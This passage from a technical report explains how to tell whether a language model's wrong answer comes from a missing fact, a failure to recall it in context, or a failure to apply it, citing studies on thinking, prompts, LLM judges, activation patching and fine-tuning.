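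One experiment tested the effect of computation alone by replacing the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with this filler. Real thinking gave 27.9% on almost the same questions. On the second set, accuracy was 45.7% with thinking off, 55.4% with filler and 56.9% with real thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so at least part of the gain came from the length and not just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

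For example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its thinking contained no recalled fact, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated filler. A tester who saw only the change from 2019 to 2018 might wrongly credit the recall instruction.

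Filler does not fully explain why thinking helps. Gekhman and colleagues let the model answer each question many times and counted the questions it got right at least once. It got fewer right with filler of any length than with real thinking. They suspected that recalling related facts makes the needed fact easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. To test this, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed those that restated the question or linked it to an answer. With thinking off, the model did better with the remaining facts in the prompt than with meaningless text of about the same length.

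For one question, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered Jitari Malla, and with filler it named the seventh king. With its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. The list doesn't contain the answer, but it gives the model a sequence to continue. In the hut problem, notes on air pressure and altitude might similarly help the model use the boiling point without having listed it.

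Recalled facts can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To allow for that, the researchers compared answers to the same question, plotting the success rate with false facts against the rate with only correct ones. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which they take as evidence that false facts do harm. But some rates are based on as few as ten answers, and random error in the rate with only correct facts also flattens the line. The harm is plausible, but these slopes may exaggerate it.

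In the recall-first condition, a false fact can look like bad reasoning. If the model writes that water boils at 96 °C in the hut and concludes that the recipe works, it has reasoned correctly from a wrong number. False or distracting facts may also explain a result in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments. Background facts from experts helped the models even when the models already knew them, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered their accuracy. On the science questions in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, a model's own statements made almost no difference.

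Models trained to think don't necessarily think in the way that best helps recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four such models. The share of right answers rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across two sets of factual questions. GPT-5.2 rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia and from 57.0% to 58.1% on the Google questions. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the cue helps recall but not maths, because the three smaller models' maths scores fell slightly. However, GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points in maths, more than it gained on either set of factual questions.

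The cue has little practical effect compared with thinking itself, which added 15 points on trivia for one of the smaller models. But a recall instruction often contains similar words, so a gain of about a point may come from those words alone.

Evidence that thinking helps with knowledge does not show that it helps with recall in particular. *IsoSci* (2026) uses pairs of science problems that share a logical structure but need facts from different fields. It attributes most of the gains from thinking to better use of those facts rather than better logic. The evidence comes from few problems, and the intervals for the share of gains that depend on knowledge are as wide as 68% to 100%. The conclusion also covers both retrieving facts and applying them, which a diagnosis has to separate.

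### The same instruction in a longer prompt

Two small studies of the car-wash question suggest that the effect of a recall instruction depends on the text around it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking in all 20 replies to the bare question. When a prompt told it to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, it correctly chose driving in 17 of 20. The prompt never mentioned cars, but it made the model state the goal before giving advice. The stated task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones.

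A different prompt described the user's Honda Civic and said it was parked in the driveway, and the model chose driving in only six of 20 replies. This prompt left out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, so it didn't test whether the model uses that fact when it is supplied. The result shows only that related details help less than having to state the goal. The paper goes further and concludes that structure matters more than information, reasoning that this prompt gave the model everything it needed.

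*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* repeated the structured prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose driving in all 20 replies in one run and all 100 in a second. The same structure did far worse inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, where the model chose driving in none of 20 replies with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

The paper attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model commit to an answer before it works through the steps. One reply outside the counted runs fits this explanation: the model first answered "walk", then explained that the car had to be driven there. The counted replies fit it less well, because with the profile that scored zero, no reply mentioned the constraint, even after the answer. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and aim for 30 to 60 words,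 and the study did not remove these instructions one at a time.

Sonnet 4.6 was also never asked the bare question, so the structure may have had no effect on its perfect score. Neither study included a version in which walking was the right answer. *The Model Says Walk* did include such versions, and a prompt to list the necessary conditions barely helped. Still, a tester who wants to know why a deployed product fails should keep the product's full prompt in place when adding the recall instruction.

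### When recalling first separates the causes

The list of facts that the model writes is more informative than the change in its score. If the list contains the right fact and the answer is still wrong, the model recalled the fact but misapplied it. Extra computation or a hint from the instruction can't explain this error, since both would make a right answer more likely. They could explain a right answer, so that result needs more careful interpretation.

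| What the model writes before answering | If the answer is now right | If the answer is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The needed fact | Probably a recall failure in context, if the controls rule out other causes | Application failure |
| A false version of the fact | Luck, or another route to the answer | The false fact may explain the error |
| Only other facts | Extra computation, priming, a hint or chance | No evidence that the fact is missing; ask for it by name |

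As in the supplied-fact condition, a right answer points to a recall failure in context only if the model passed the statement check and did not write the fact in its original attempt. The tester also needs to control for the extra writing, for example by having the model write a paragraph of similar length about the history of mountain huts before it answers in the hut case. If that fixes as many errors as listing facts does, the recall instruction helped only by adding computation. The tester can again use the version of the recipe that needs water at 85 °C to check whether the model has just become cautious.

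The model also has to write the list before it chooses an answer. With thinking on, it may solve the problem before writing the list, and may then list only facts that support its answer. The tester should either turn thinking off for both the original question and the recall-first condition or, if the product shows the thinking in full, look for the fact there.

Asking the model to recall relevant facts first is least informative about the cause of a failure when the model lists the wrong facts and fails again. If the task requires a boiling point, for example, the model would do this whether it didn't know the boiling point or knew it but didn't see that it mattered. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to ask the model what the boiling point is.

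## Assigning each failure to a cause

The results of all four measurements on the hut problem often point to one cause. The table gives the likely interpretation of each combination of results. As before, "right" and "wrong" mean right or wrong on most of several tries, and "listed" means the model wrote down the needed fact when told to recall relevant facts.

| Statement check | Applied question | Fact supplied | Recall first | Likely reading |
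|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Wrong | Right | Listed, right | Recall failure in context |
| Pass | Wrong | Right | Not listed, wrong | Recall failure in context that a general reminder doesn't fix |
| Pass | Wrong | Right | Listed, wrong | Recall failure in context or application failure |
| Pass | Wrong | Wrong | Any | Application failure, or a second fact is missing |
| Fail | Wrong | Right | Listed, right | Recall failure on request |
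| Fail | Wrong | Right | Not listed, wrong | Missing fact or recall failure on request |
| Fail | Wrong | Wrong | Any | Missing or unrecalled fact, and application failure as well |
| Pass | Right | Wrong | Any | No failure to explain, but the added sentence misleads the model |
| Pass | Right | Right | Any | The model uses the fact, if it also gets the matched version right |
| Fail | Right | Any | Any | Right answer without the fact, or a check that is too hard |

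For some rows, the tester needs to look more closely at what the model wrote. Suppose the model solves the hut problem when the tester supplies the boiling point, but fails after listing the boiling point and six other facts on its own. The other facts may have distracted it. If its original working already included the boiling point, the original error was an application failure. If not, the model failed to recall the fact while working on the problem, and it also has some trouble applying it.

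If the model fails the check and solves the problem only when given the fact, the model may lack the fact or may have failed to recall it when asked. The retests recommended for failed checks can help distinguish the two cases.

If a model can't state the boiling point and still approves the recipe when the prompt gives the boiling point, it has both a recall failure and an application failure. The tester should record both, because teaching the model the fact would not correct its answer.

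Correct answers should be examined too. A model that fails the check but correctly rejects the 95 °C recipe may be rejecting every recipe set on a mountain, or it may have worked out the boiling point from the air pressure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 1,000 applied questions, each depending on a different fact, and the model passes the statement check for 800 of the facts. It gets 240 of the 800 questions that depend on those facts wrong. With the fact in the prompt, it gets 150 of the 240 right.

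The model gets 150 of the 240 questions right when the tester supplies the fact, but it gets 30 right when the tester asks them again with nothing added. Supplying the fact therefore accounts for a net gain of about 120 correct answers, half of the 240. The controls for extra text and for hints may lower this gain further, so reporting all 150 as recall failures in context would overcount them. The 90 questions that the model still gets wrong with the fact supplied are only candidates for application failure.

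The 200 questions whose facts the model couldn't state are also useful. Suppose it gets 60 of them right anyway, or 30%. If guesses and shortcuts work equally often on the other 800, some of the 560 right answers there don't depend on the fact either. Let u be the share of the 800 on which the model uses the fact successfully. It gets 70% of the 800 right, so

0.70 = u + 0.30 × (1 − u),

which gives u ≈ 0.57. The model then uses the fact on about 457 questions and gets another 103 right by some other route. It fails to recall or apply the fact on about 343 questions, not 240. This estimate is rough, because facts that a model can't state tend to be obscure, and questions about them may be easier or harder to guess. Matched versions of each question would show more directly which right answers depend on the fact.

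### Why failed questions improve by chance

If a tester repeats only the questions a model failed, the model will, on average, do better on them the second time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 800 questions right. It will fail about 80 on the first try. If the tester asks the same model those 80 questions again, unchanged, it will get about 72 right, because its first failures were due to chance.

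If p is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, the expected share of failures that a rerun rescues is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

with both sums over all the questions in the first round. Questions that the model always fails add nothing to the top of this fraction, so a low rescue rate suggests that most of the failures are stable.

The 30 rescues in the example could come from 120 questions that the model gets right half the time. It would fail about 60 of these in the first round and about 30 of those again on the rerun. Subtracting the 30 rescues would therefore still leave about 30 unstable questions among the failures. Asking each question several times before counting it as a failure removes more of them.

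Some chance failures remain even when each question is asked several times and the majority answer is counted. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *ChemExplain*, asked models each chemistry question three times and used the majority answer. When they repeated this procedure on questions that GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-VL-8B had failed, 12% to 20% of the answers came out correct, depending on the model and the type of error. Chance also affected correct answers. On 100 questions that both models had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.4 got 96 right on the rerun and Qwen got 92.

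### Several facts that the model recalls unreliably

Suppose a question needs three facts, and the model states each one correctly 90% of the time when asked for it directly. If its misses are independent, it recalls all three in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of attempts. It will get the other 27% or so wrong even if its reasoning is perfect and the facts are no harder to recall within the question.

A tester who marks all three facts as known will probably misread those errors. Supplying the facts fixes the errors, so they look like recall failures in context, but the model recalls each fact as reliably here as it does on request. A stricter pass mark reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that scores 14 out of 16 on each of three facts, the lowest passing score on the recommended check, can be expected to recall all three together about 67% of the time.

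The remedy is to compare the model's accuracy on the applied question with the accuracy predicted from how often it recalls each fact separately. Suppose the question requires three facts, each recalled in 90% of attempts. The misses may not be independent. If they never coincide, at least one fact is missing in 30% of attempts, and if they always coincide, in 10%. Accuracy from 70% to 90% is therefore consistent with flawless reasoning, and only accuracy clearly below 70% would show that something else went wrong.

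### When the statement check is too lenient

A model can pass a lenient check, such as Jullien and colleagues' true-or-false probes about metformin, without knowing the fact. A tester who runs only that check and the applied question may then mistake a missing fact for an application failure.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, measured how often a model passes a lenient check on a fact after failing a stricter one. They used a strong model to turn documents into a network of linked facts and to write questions about small pieces of it. They tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recognising facts in multiple-choice questions, recalling them in fill-in-the-blank questions, and using them in open-ended ones. The model picked the right option for 37.8% of the items on which it had failed to fill in the blank.

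At that rate, about 76 of the 200 facts that failed the check in the invented example would have passed a multiple-choice check. If the model again guessed 30% of the applied questions correctly, it would get about 53 of the 76 wrong. A tester using multiple choice would count all 53 as failures to use a known fact. If the tester then supplied the facts, the model would probably answer most of these questions correctly, and the tester would mistake missing facts for recall failures in context.

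Jiang and colleagues also looked at which facts the model knew when it failed an open-ended question. They use "application failure" for any wrong answer to a question that requires application, whatever the cause.

| Type of question failed | Neither recognised nor recalled the associated facts | Recalled all the associated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Reasoning | 36.6% | 5.3% |
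| Application | 29.1% | 13.3% |

The results were mixed for the remaining 57.6% of failed application questions. For example, the model sometimes recognised a fact but couldn't recall it. Under this report's definitions, only the 13.3% are clear candidates for a recall failure in context or an application failure. In the other 86.7%, the model failed to recall at least one associated fact when asked for it. A tester who assumed that the model knew the facts would have been wrong in most of these cases.

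But this doesn't show that a missing or unrecalled fact caused 86.7% of the errors. Jiang and colleagues did not supply the facts and ask again, so the model might have failed even with them. Recalling every fact is also a demanding standard when there are many. A model that recalls each of five facts 67% of the time, independently, recalls all five only about 13.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare these failures with questions the model got right, where it may also have failed to recall some associated facts. On the other hand, the 13.3% may be too high, because the questions may have needed facts that nobody tested, as they acknowledge.

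The model was also small and ran with thinking off. One of the two document collections came from a company's internal safety and compliance rules, much of which was probably not in a public model's training data. Leading models tested on Wikipedia facts would be missing far fewer of them.

Jiang and colleagues use their diagnoses to select training examples, because a selection based only on the failed question would mean the same remedy whatever the cause of the failure.

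### Uncertainty in paired results

In the invented example, the tester asked the same 240 questions with and without the supplied fact. The two totals, 150 and 30, don't show how individual answers changed, so the tester should also report the full counts, which might be as follows.

| | Right with the fact | Wrong with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the rerun | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong on the rerun | 125 | 85 |

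Only the questions with different results in the two conditions say anything about the effect of the fact. Let b be the 125 that the model got right only with the fact, and c the 5 that it got right only without it. With n questions in all, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

This gives a gain of 50 percentage points, with an interval from about 43 to 57, or 104 to 136 questions. Since c is five, the added sentence may also have spoiled a few answers, though chance could explain that many.

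For small samples, the exact McNemar test is better. If the fact made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The test calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes. Ten changes for the better and five for the worse give p = 0.30, which is weak evidence of an effect, while eighteen and two give p = 0.0004.

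These calculations treat the questions as independent. Versions of the same scenario are not, so the tester should resample whole scenarios when computing a confidence interval. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 engineering problems, each in 15 versions with different numbers. It resamples the problems instead of the 2,250 versions, because a model that misunderstands one version of a problem will often misunderstand the others.

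They also use Holm's method to correct for testing many comparisons. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one misses its threshold. Without a correction, a tester who compares four prompts on three kinds of error could easily find an "effect" by luck.

When a row of the decision table fits more than one cause, the tester can report a range, because statistics can't determine which cause is right. For example, if 20 of the 90 remaining failures might be due to a second missing fact, the tester can report 70 to 90 application failures, along with the interval for sampling error.

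### Having a judge read the working

Showing each wrong answer to another model and having it name the cause takes less work, since it needs only one extra reply per error and no new questions. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to label each step of its working as memory or reasoning, then had GPT-4o sort the model's errors by cause. GPT-4o classified 98.3% of the errors on one set of questions as reasoning failures, and 78% to 79% on two others. The researchers conclude that the model uses its knowledge successfully and mainly needs to reason better.

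With only two labels, a fact that the model knows but never mentions can easily count as a reasoning error. One example in the paper asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank rather than a library, a department store or a mall. According to the paper, the model's knowledge was accurate but it missed this nuance while reasoning. That could describe either a recall failure in context or an application failure, and asking the model separately why banks have revolving doors would help to tell them apart.

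Even with more labels, the results can depend on the order in which they are tried. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for several kinds of error in 1,546 wrong answers to maths problems. One kind was noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. Of the wrong answers, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one kind of error, but the program gave each answer only the first label that matched. Changing the order of the labels moved the share of answers labelled as dropping or misusing a detail from 26.4% to 76.4%. A diagnosis that always tries "missing fact" before "application failure" has the same flaw, which is a further reason to record both when both fit.

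Beesetty also compared the judge with native speakers of the 11 languages in the test, using Cohen's κ,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge and the speakers reached a κ of 0.932 on whether an answer was correct. Their κ was only 0.093 on whether the model had dropped a detail, because they agreed in 50.7% of cases and chance would give 45.7%.

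The category was clear enough for a second group of speakers to agree with the first at 0.659. The main problem was the judge's instructions. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same definition, example and yes-or-no question as the people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636, from 0.147 for its original labels, on the cases where both gave a definite answer. When a judge disagrees with one person, a tester should therefore consult a second person before blaming either the judge or the category.

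Part of the disagreement came from a faulty problem. The Chinese and Bengali versions of a question about the share of puppies with spots left out the words "with spots", which changed the right answer from 89% to 11%, so models that answered 11% had correctly solved the problem they were given. The judge, which had the original answer key, still marked 27 of 32 such replies as dropping a detail, while the two groups of speakers marked 4 and 8 of them. A wrong answer key can make correct answers look like application failures in any of the tests described here, and a judge may also give a plausible explanation for these apparent failures.

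Judges sometimes do better. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which labels errors made by AI agents on reasoning tasks, the judge agreed with two people about as well (average κ of 0.538) as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.472). At that level of agreement, any single label is still uncertain, whether the judge or a person assigned it.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges,

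n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation],

gives 10 / 2.89, so the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A small set of errors that the tester has diagnosed with the four measurements would do more to show where the judges go wrong together.

A judge may also overlook a false rule when the final answer is right. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and each of four judges flagged at most about a third of them.

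### Checking the labels by supplying what was missing

If a label is right, supplying what the model supposedly lacked should correct the answer, and supplying something else should not. *ChemExplain* applies this test to labels from human experts. Each of its questions shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction and describes an effect, such as resistance to oxidation. The model must choose which of four visible features is mainly responsible for it.

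A chemist read the models' working on 600 of these questions and sorted each wrong answer into one of three kinds. In a perception error, the model misread the drawing. In a knowledge gap, it identified the features but lacked the chemical knowledge linking them to the effect. In an attribution error, it identified the features and had the relevant knowledge, but chose the wrong feature as the main cause. Three other chemists sorted all 850 errors again and gave the same label in 96.5% of cases.

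Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B the questions the models had failed, adding a description of the structures, the relevant chemistry, or both. The chemistry notes covered all four options in similar detail and did not rank them, which guards against the leaks described earlier. The table shows the percentage of answers that became right.

| Model and kind of error | Rerun | Structure added | Chemistry added | Both added |
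|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, perception (10) | 20.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4, knowledge (30) | 16.7% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4, attribution (100) | 14.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, perception (60) | 15.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen, knowledge (90) | 13.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen, attribution (150) | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The labels predicted well which kind of help would correct an error. Giving the models the chemistry corrected most of the knowledge gaps and few of the other errors, while giving them descriptions of the structures corrected most of the perception errors. For GPT-5.4's knowledge gaps, 18 answers were right only with the chemistry and 2 only on the rerun. This difference and the similar one for Qwen would remain significant after Holm's correction for all 18 comparisons in the study, but the results for GPT-5.4's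 ten perception errors would not.

Neither kind of information helped much with attribution errors. With both, GPT-5.4 went from 14 correct answers to 19, as ten wrong answers became right and five right answers became wrong. The interval for this gain runs from about −3 to 13 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one close to the 53 points that the chemistry information added for knowledge gaps.

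Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution errors happen because the models misjudge which feature matters most, not because they lack knowledge. In this report's terms, these would be application failures. However, the notes deliberately never ranked the options, so they couldn't supply a fact that a chemist may know, such as that one effect usually outweighs another in a certain class of molecule. The study's comparison with a chemist suggests that such knowledge matters. He got 94.1% right on questions in his field and 42.3% on the rest. Of the questions on which GPT-5.4 made attribution errors, most of those he also missed were outside his field. Some of the errors may therefore come from missing facts about which effects dominate.

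A knowledge gap in this scheme can be a missing fact or either kind of recall failure, because the study had no separate statement check. Asking GPT-5.4 about the chemistry behind its 30 knowledge gaps, in new conversations and without the drawings, would help separate these cases. Chemists assigned the labels after reading every reply closely, so the success of their labels doesn't show that an AI judge's labels would pass the same test.

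Gull and colleagues made a rougher comparison of this kind. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation slips. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b made the most conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula. When the researchers gave three models the governing equations, only gpt-oss-20b clearly improved, by 6.8 percentage points. This improvement fits the experts' labels, but part of it came from the model leaving fewer answers blank, and the researchers compared whole models instead of individual errors.

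A tester with thousands of errors can combine the two methods by having a judge label every error, then running the statement check and the supplied-fact condition on a random sample from each label. If supplying the fact corrects 70% of the sampled "knowledge" errors and a rerun without it corrects 15%, the label is useful on average, though it may be wrong in a particular case.

### What a verdict says about belief

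Whether a model still believes a fact it fails to use depends on how belief is defined. On one common view, believing something means having a representation of it in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that astronomers have reclassified Pluto, and who may store that fact and recall it when needed. The stored item can be called the belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some stored beliefs are easier to reach than others and that recall varies with the prompt.

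If models can have beliefs in this sense, a model with either kind of recall failure still believes the fact, and it lacks the belief only when the fact is missing from the model. Even hidden knowledge that a model never states, such as Gemma 2's knowledge of who made the Volvo B58, would count as belief.

In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo use the example of Jack to show why a mind may need an access table. Asked where his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives, Jack can say at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say he believes that Beatrice lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. An access table avoids both errors by giving each question its own row. A model with a recall failure in context would have a table like Jack's.

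| Circumstance | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the boiling point at 3,000 metres | Water boils there at about 90 °C |
| Someone asks whether the 95 °C recipe works in the hut | Nothing about the boiling point |

Elga and Rayo hold that an ordinary claim about belief implies a cluster of ways to act and react, and that the claim is appropriate only if enough of these follow from the table. Having the information in one row is therefore not enough for belief. If a model states the boiling point on request, the claim that it believes this fact is weak when it uses the fact in only one cooking problem out of ten, and strong when it uses it in nine. They give no threshold, because they think the relation between belief and access is too messy for a simple rule.

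The circumstances also have to be broad enough to explain something, because a table with a separate row for every question would only list the model's answers. Finding that a model recalls boiling points in cooking problems but not in questions about sterilising instruments would be more informative than a single verdict about the hut.

Application failures are harder to fit into the table, because someone who has the information and uses it sensibly should reject the recipe. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) extend their account to people who miss the consequences of what they know. They represent one mind by several sets of degrees of belief, each tied to a particular choice, and allow obvious logical information to become available as attention shifts. The philosopher Schwarz agrees that overlooking an easy checkmate is a problem of access, not ignorance,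 but calls the picture of separate fragments a crude simplification. On Elga and Rayo's account, a model that reads "90 °C" and still approves the recipe may lack access to the conclusion that the water can't get hot enough. Its application failure would also be a failure of access, but supplying the boiling point again would not fix it.

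## Confirming the cause inside the model and by retraining

The tests so far use only the model's written output. Two further checks can support or undermine a diagnosis. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can change its internal activity while it answers. Those who can train the model can try the repair that suits the diagnosed cause and see whether the failure goes away.

### Layers and activation patching

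A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model keeps a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates these lists and passes them to the next. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines which token comes next. Researchers call the numbers at a given token and layer an activation, or internal state.

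*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to test what an activation does. Researchers save the activation from one run of the model, write it over the corresponding activation in a run on different text, and see how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researchers then rerun the Colosseum sentence with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

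In the hut problem, a researcher could save an activation while the model generates the boiling point and insert it while the model processes the recipe. If the model then rejected the recipe, the result would mean much the same as success in the supplied-fact condition, because the patch brings in the boiling point from outside the recipe run. A patch that only moves the recipe run's own activity to another layer is more informative, because it uses only what the model had already computed in that run.

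*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of patching activations and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions. It also gives tentative evidence that some patching methods make the model behave abnormally.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

In the July 2026 study mentioned in the first section, Dai and colleagues taught models new facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The facts came from STaRK, a collection of biomedical and academic data, and the models could answer at most 6% of questions about them before the training. Afterward, the models could repeat the facts but rarely chain them, a failure Dai and colleagues call the Knowing–Using Gap. They then moved activity between layers in these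 models.

In the main experiments, a model learned 1,000 facts at a time as questions and answers. It might learn that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model then had to answer which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses.

For questions that require chaining facts together, Dai and colleagues copied the activation at the name in the question ("embryo") from one layer to another and let the run continue. Accuracy rose from 8–18% to 32–54% for the biomedical facts and from 5–8% to 18–31% for the academic ones. Copying from early or late layers into middle ones worked best. They infer that fine-tuning stores the facts where the middle layers, which join facts together, don't receive them.

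These gains are a best case, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. With 28 layers, that allows 784 attempts per question. For comparison, the researchers inserted activity from an unrelated question, but only at the layer it came from, which allows 28 attempts. The table shows the results for biomedical facts.

| Chained questions right | As trained | With written steps | Unrelated activity inserted | Own activity moved |
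|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Even unrelated activity added about 7 points, so some of the recoveries are luck. A control with 784 attempts might have added more. With written steps, the largest of these models reached 39.0% in a single attempt.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. In about 500 further runs, Qwen2.5 7B had memorised the facts but never learned to answer the chained question. In these runs, patching at the name gave an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random position in the question.

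Dai and colleagues also built a repair that needs no patching when the model answers. While training the model on single facts, they added a training target that pulled the name's activation at a middle layer towards its activation at a later layer. They chose the layers in a pilot on one model and used the same relative depths for the others. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% for the two smaller Qwen models, and by about two percentage points for the two smaller Llama models. This gain doesn't depend on a search through layers, but the models still got more than 80% of the chained questions wrong.

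The repair is also only weak evidence about where the facts were. In the pilot, pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.9%, so the information need not have come from a late layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation for why a similar patch, from deeper layers to shallower ones, helps with chained questions. It suggests that the shallow layers recall the later items in the chain too weakly, and that the patch strengthens this recall. The failure would still be one of recall, but no fact would be in the wrong place.

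### A rival explanation

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, agrees that the model can still do the second step but attributes the failure to the form in which fine-tuning records the new fact. In one example, fine-tuning teaches Qwen2.5 7B that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the model answers "Latvia". According to Shi, the model has learned to say "Latvia", but the second step needs the internal state the model has when it reads about Latvia.

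To test this, Shi took that state from a sentence of the form "This is about Latvia" and inserted it where the question describes the skater's country. Across 213 such questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how the fact had been taught, to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated item gave at most 20%. The result shows that the second step works once it has the bridge in a usable form. Unlike the patch within a single run, this one supplies the bridge, much as writing "Latvia" in the prompt does, so it can't show that the model had recalled Latvia on its own.

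Shi then trained models so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" produces nearly the same internal state as the word "Latvia". Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Before training, it answered 54% of the same questions correctly using its original facts. On questions from Balesni and colleagues that combine a fact about a fictional person with a fact about a real item, the new training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the real item was named.

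The repair by Dai and colleagues scored 11% to 25% on three models in this comparison, below the 30% that ordinary fine-tuning scored on each. This doesn't refute their diagnosis, because the tasks differ, and different kinds of training may leave facts unusable for different reasons. Shi replaced known facts in separate small edits and relied on what the model already knew for the second step, whereas Dai and colleagues taught both facts from scratch, among a thousand others.

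Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew from its original training, then asked it new chained questions whose parts it could answer separately. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%, so seeing the facts again can't explain the gain.

### Later layers that only output the answer

The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues used a model small enough to train from scratch. It had eight layers and learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented items, along with 273,600 questions that each joined two of those facts. The model could not join two facts if the second had appeared only on its own in training.

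By layer 5, the model had formed a representation of the bridge, so the first step was not the problem. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right final answer when the researchers replaced this representation with one of the same item from a different fact. It had therefore learned a representation of the bridge that did not depend on which fact led to it.

The failure was in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers must look up the second fact. They had learned to do this only for facts that had been the second step in training questions. To check, the researchers stopped the upper three layers from reading the position that held the first item or the bridge. Accuracy on single facts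 hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero.

This diagnosis suggests training the upper layers to look up facts. Zhang and colleagues gave those layers the single facts as internal states instead of words, and the model became much better at the two-hop questions it had failed, though it saw none of them during this step.

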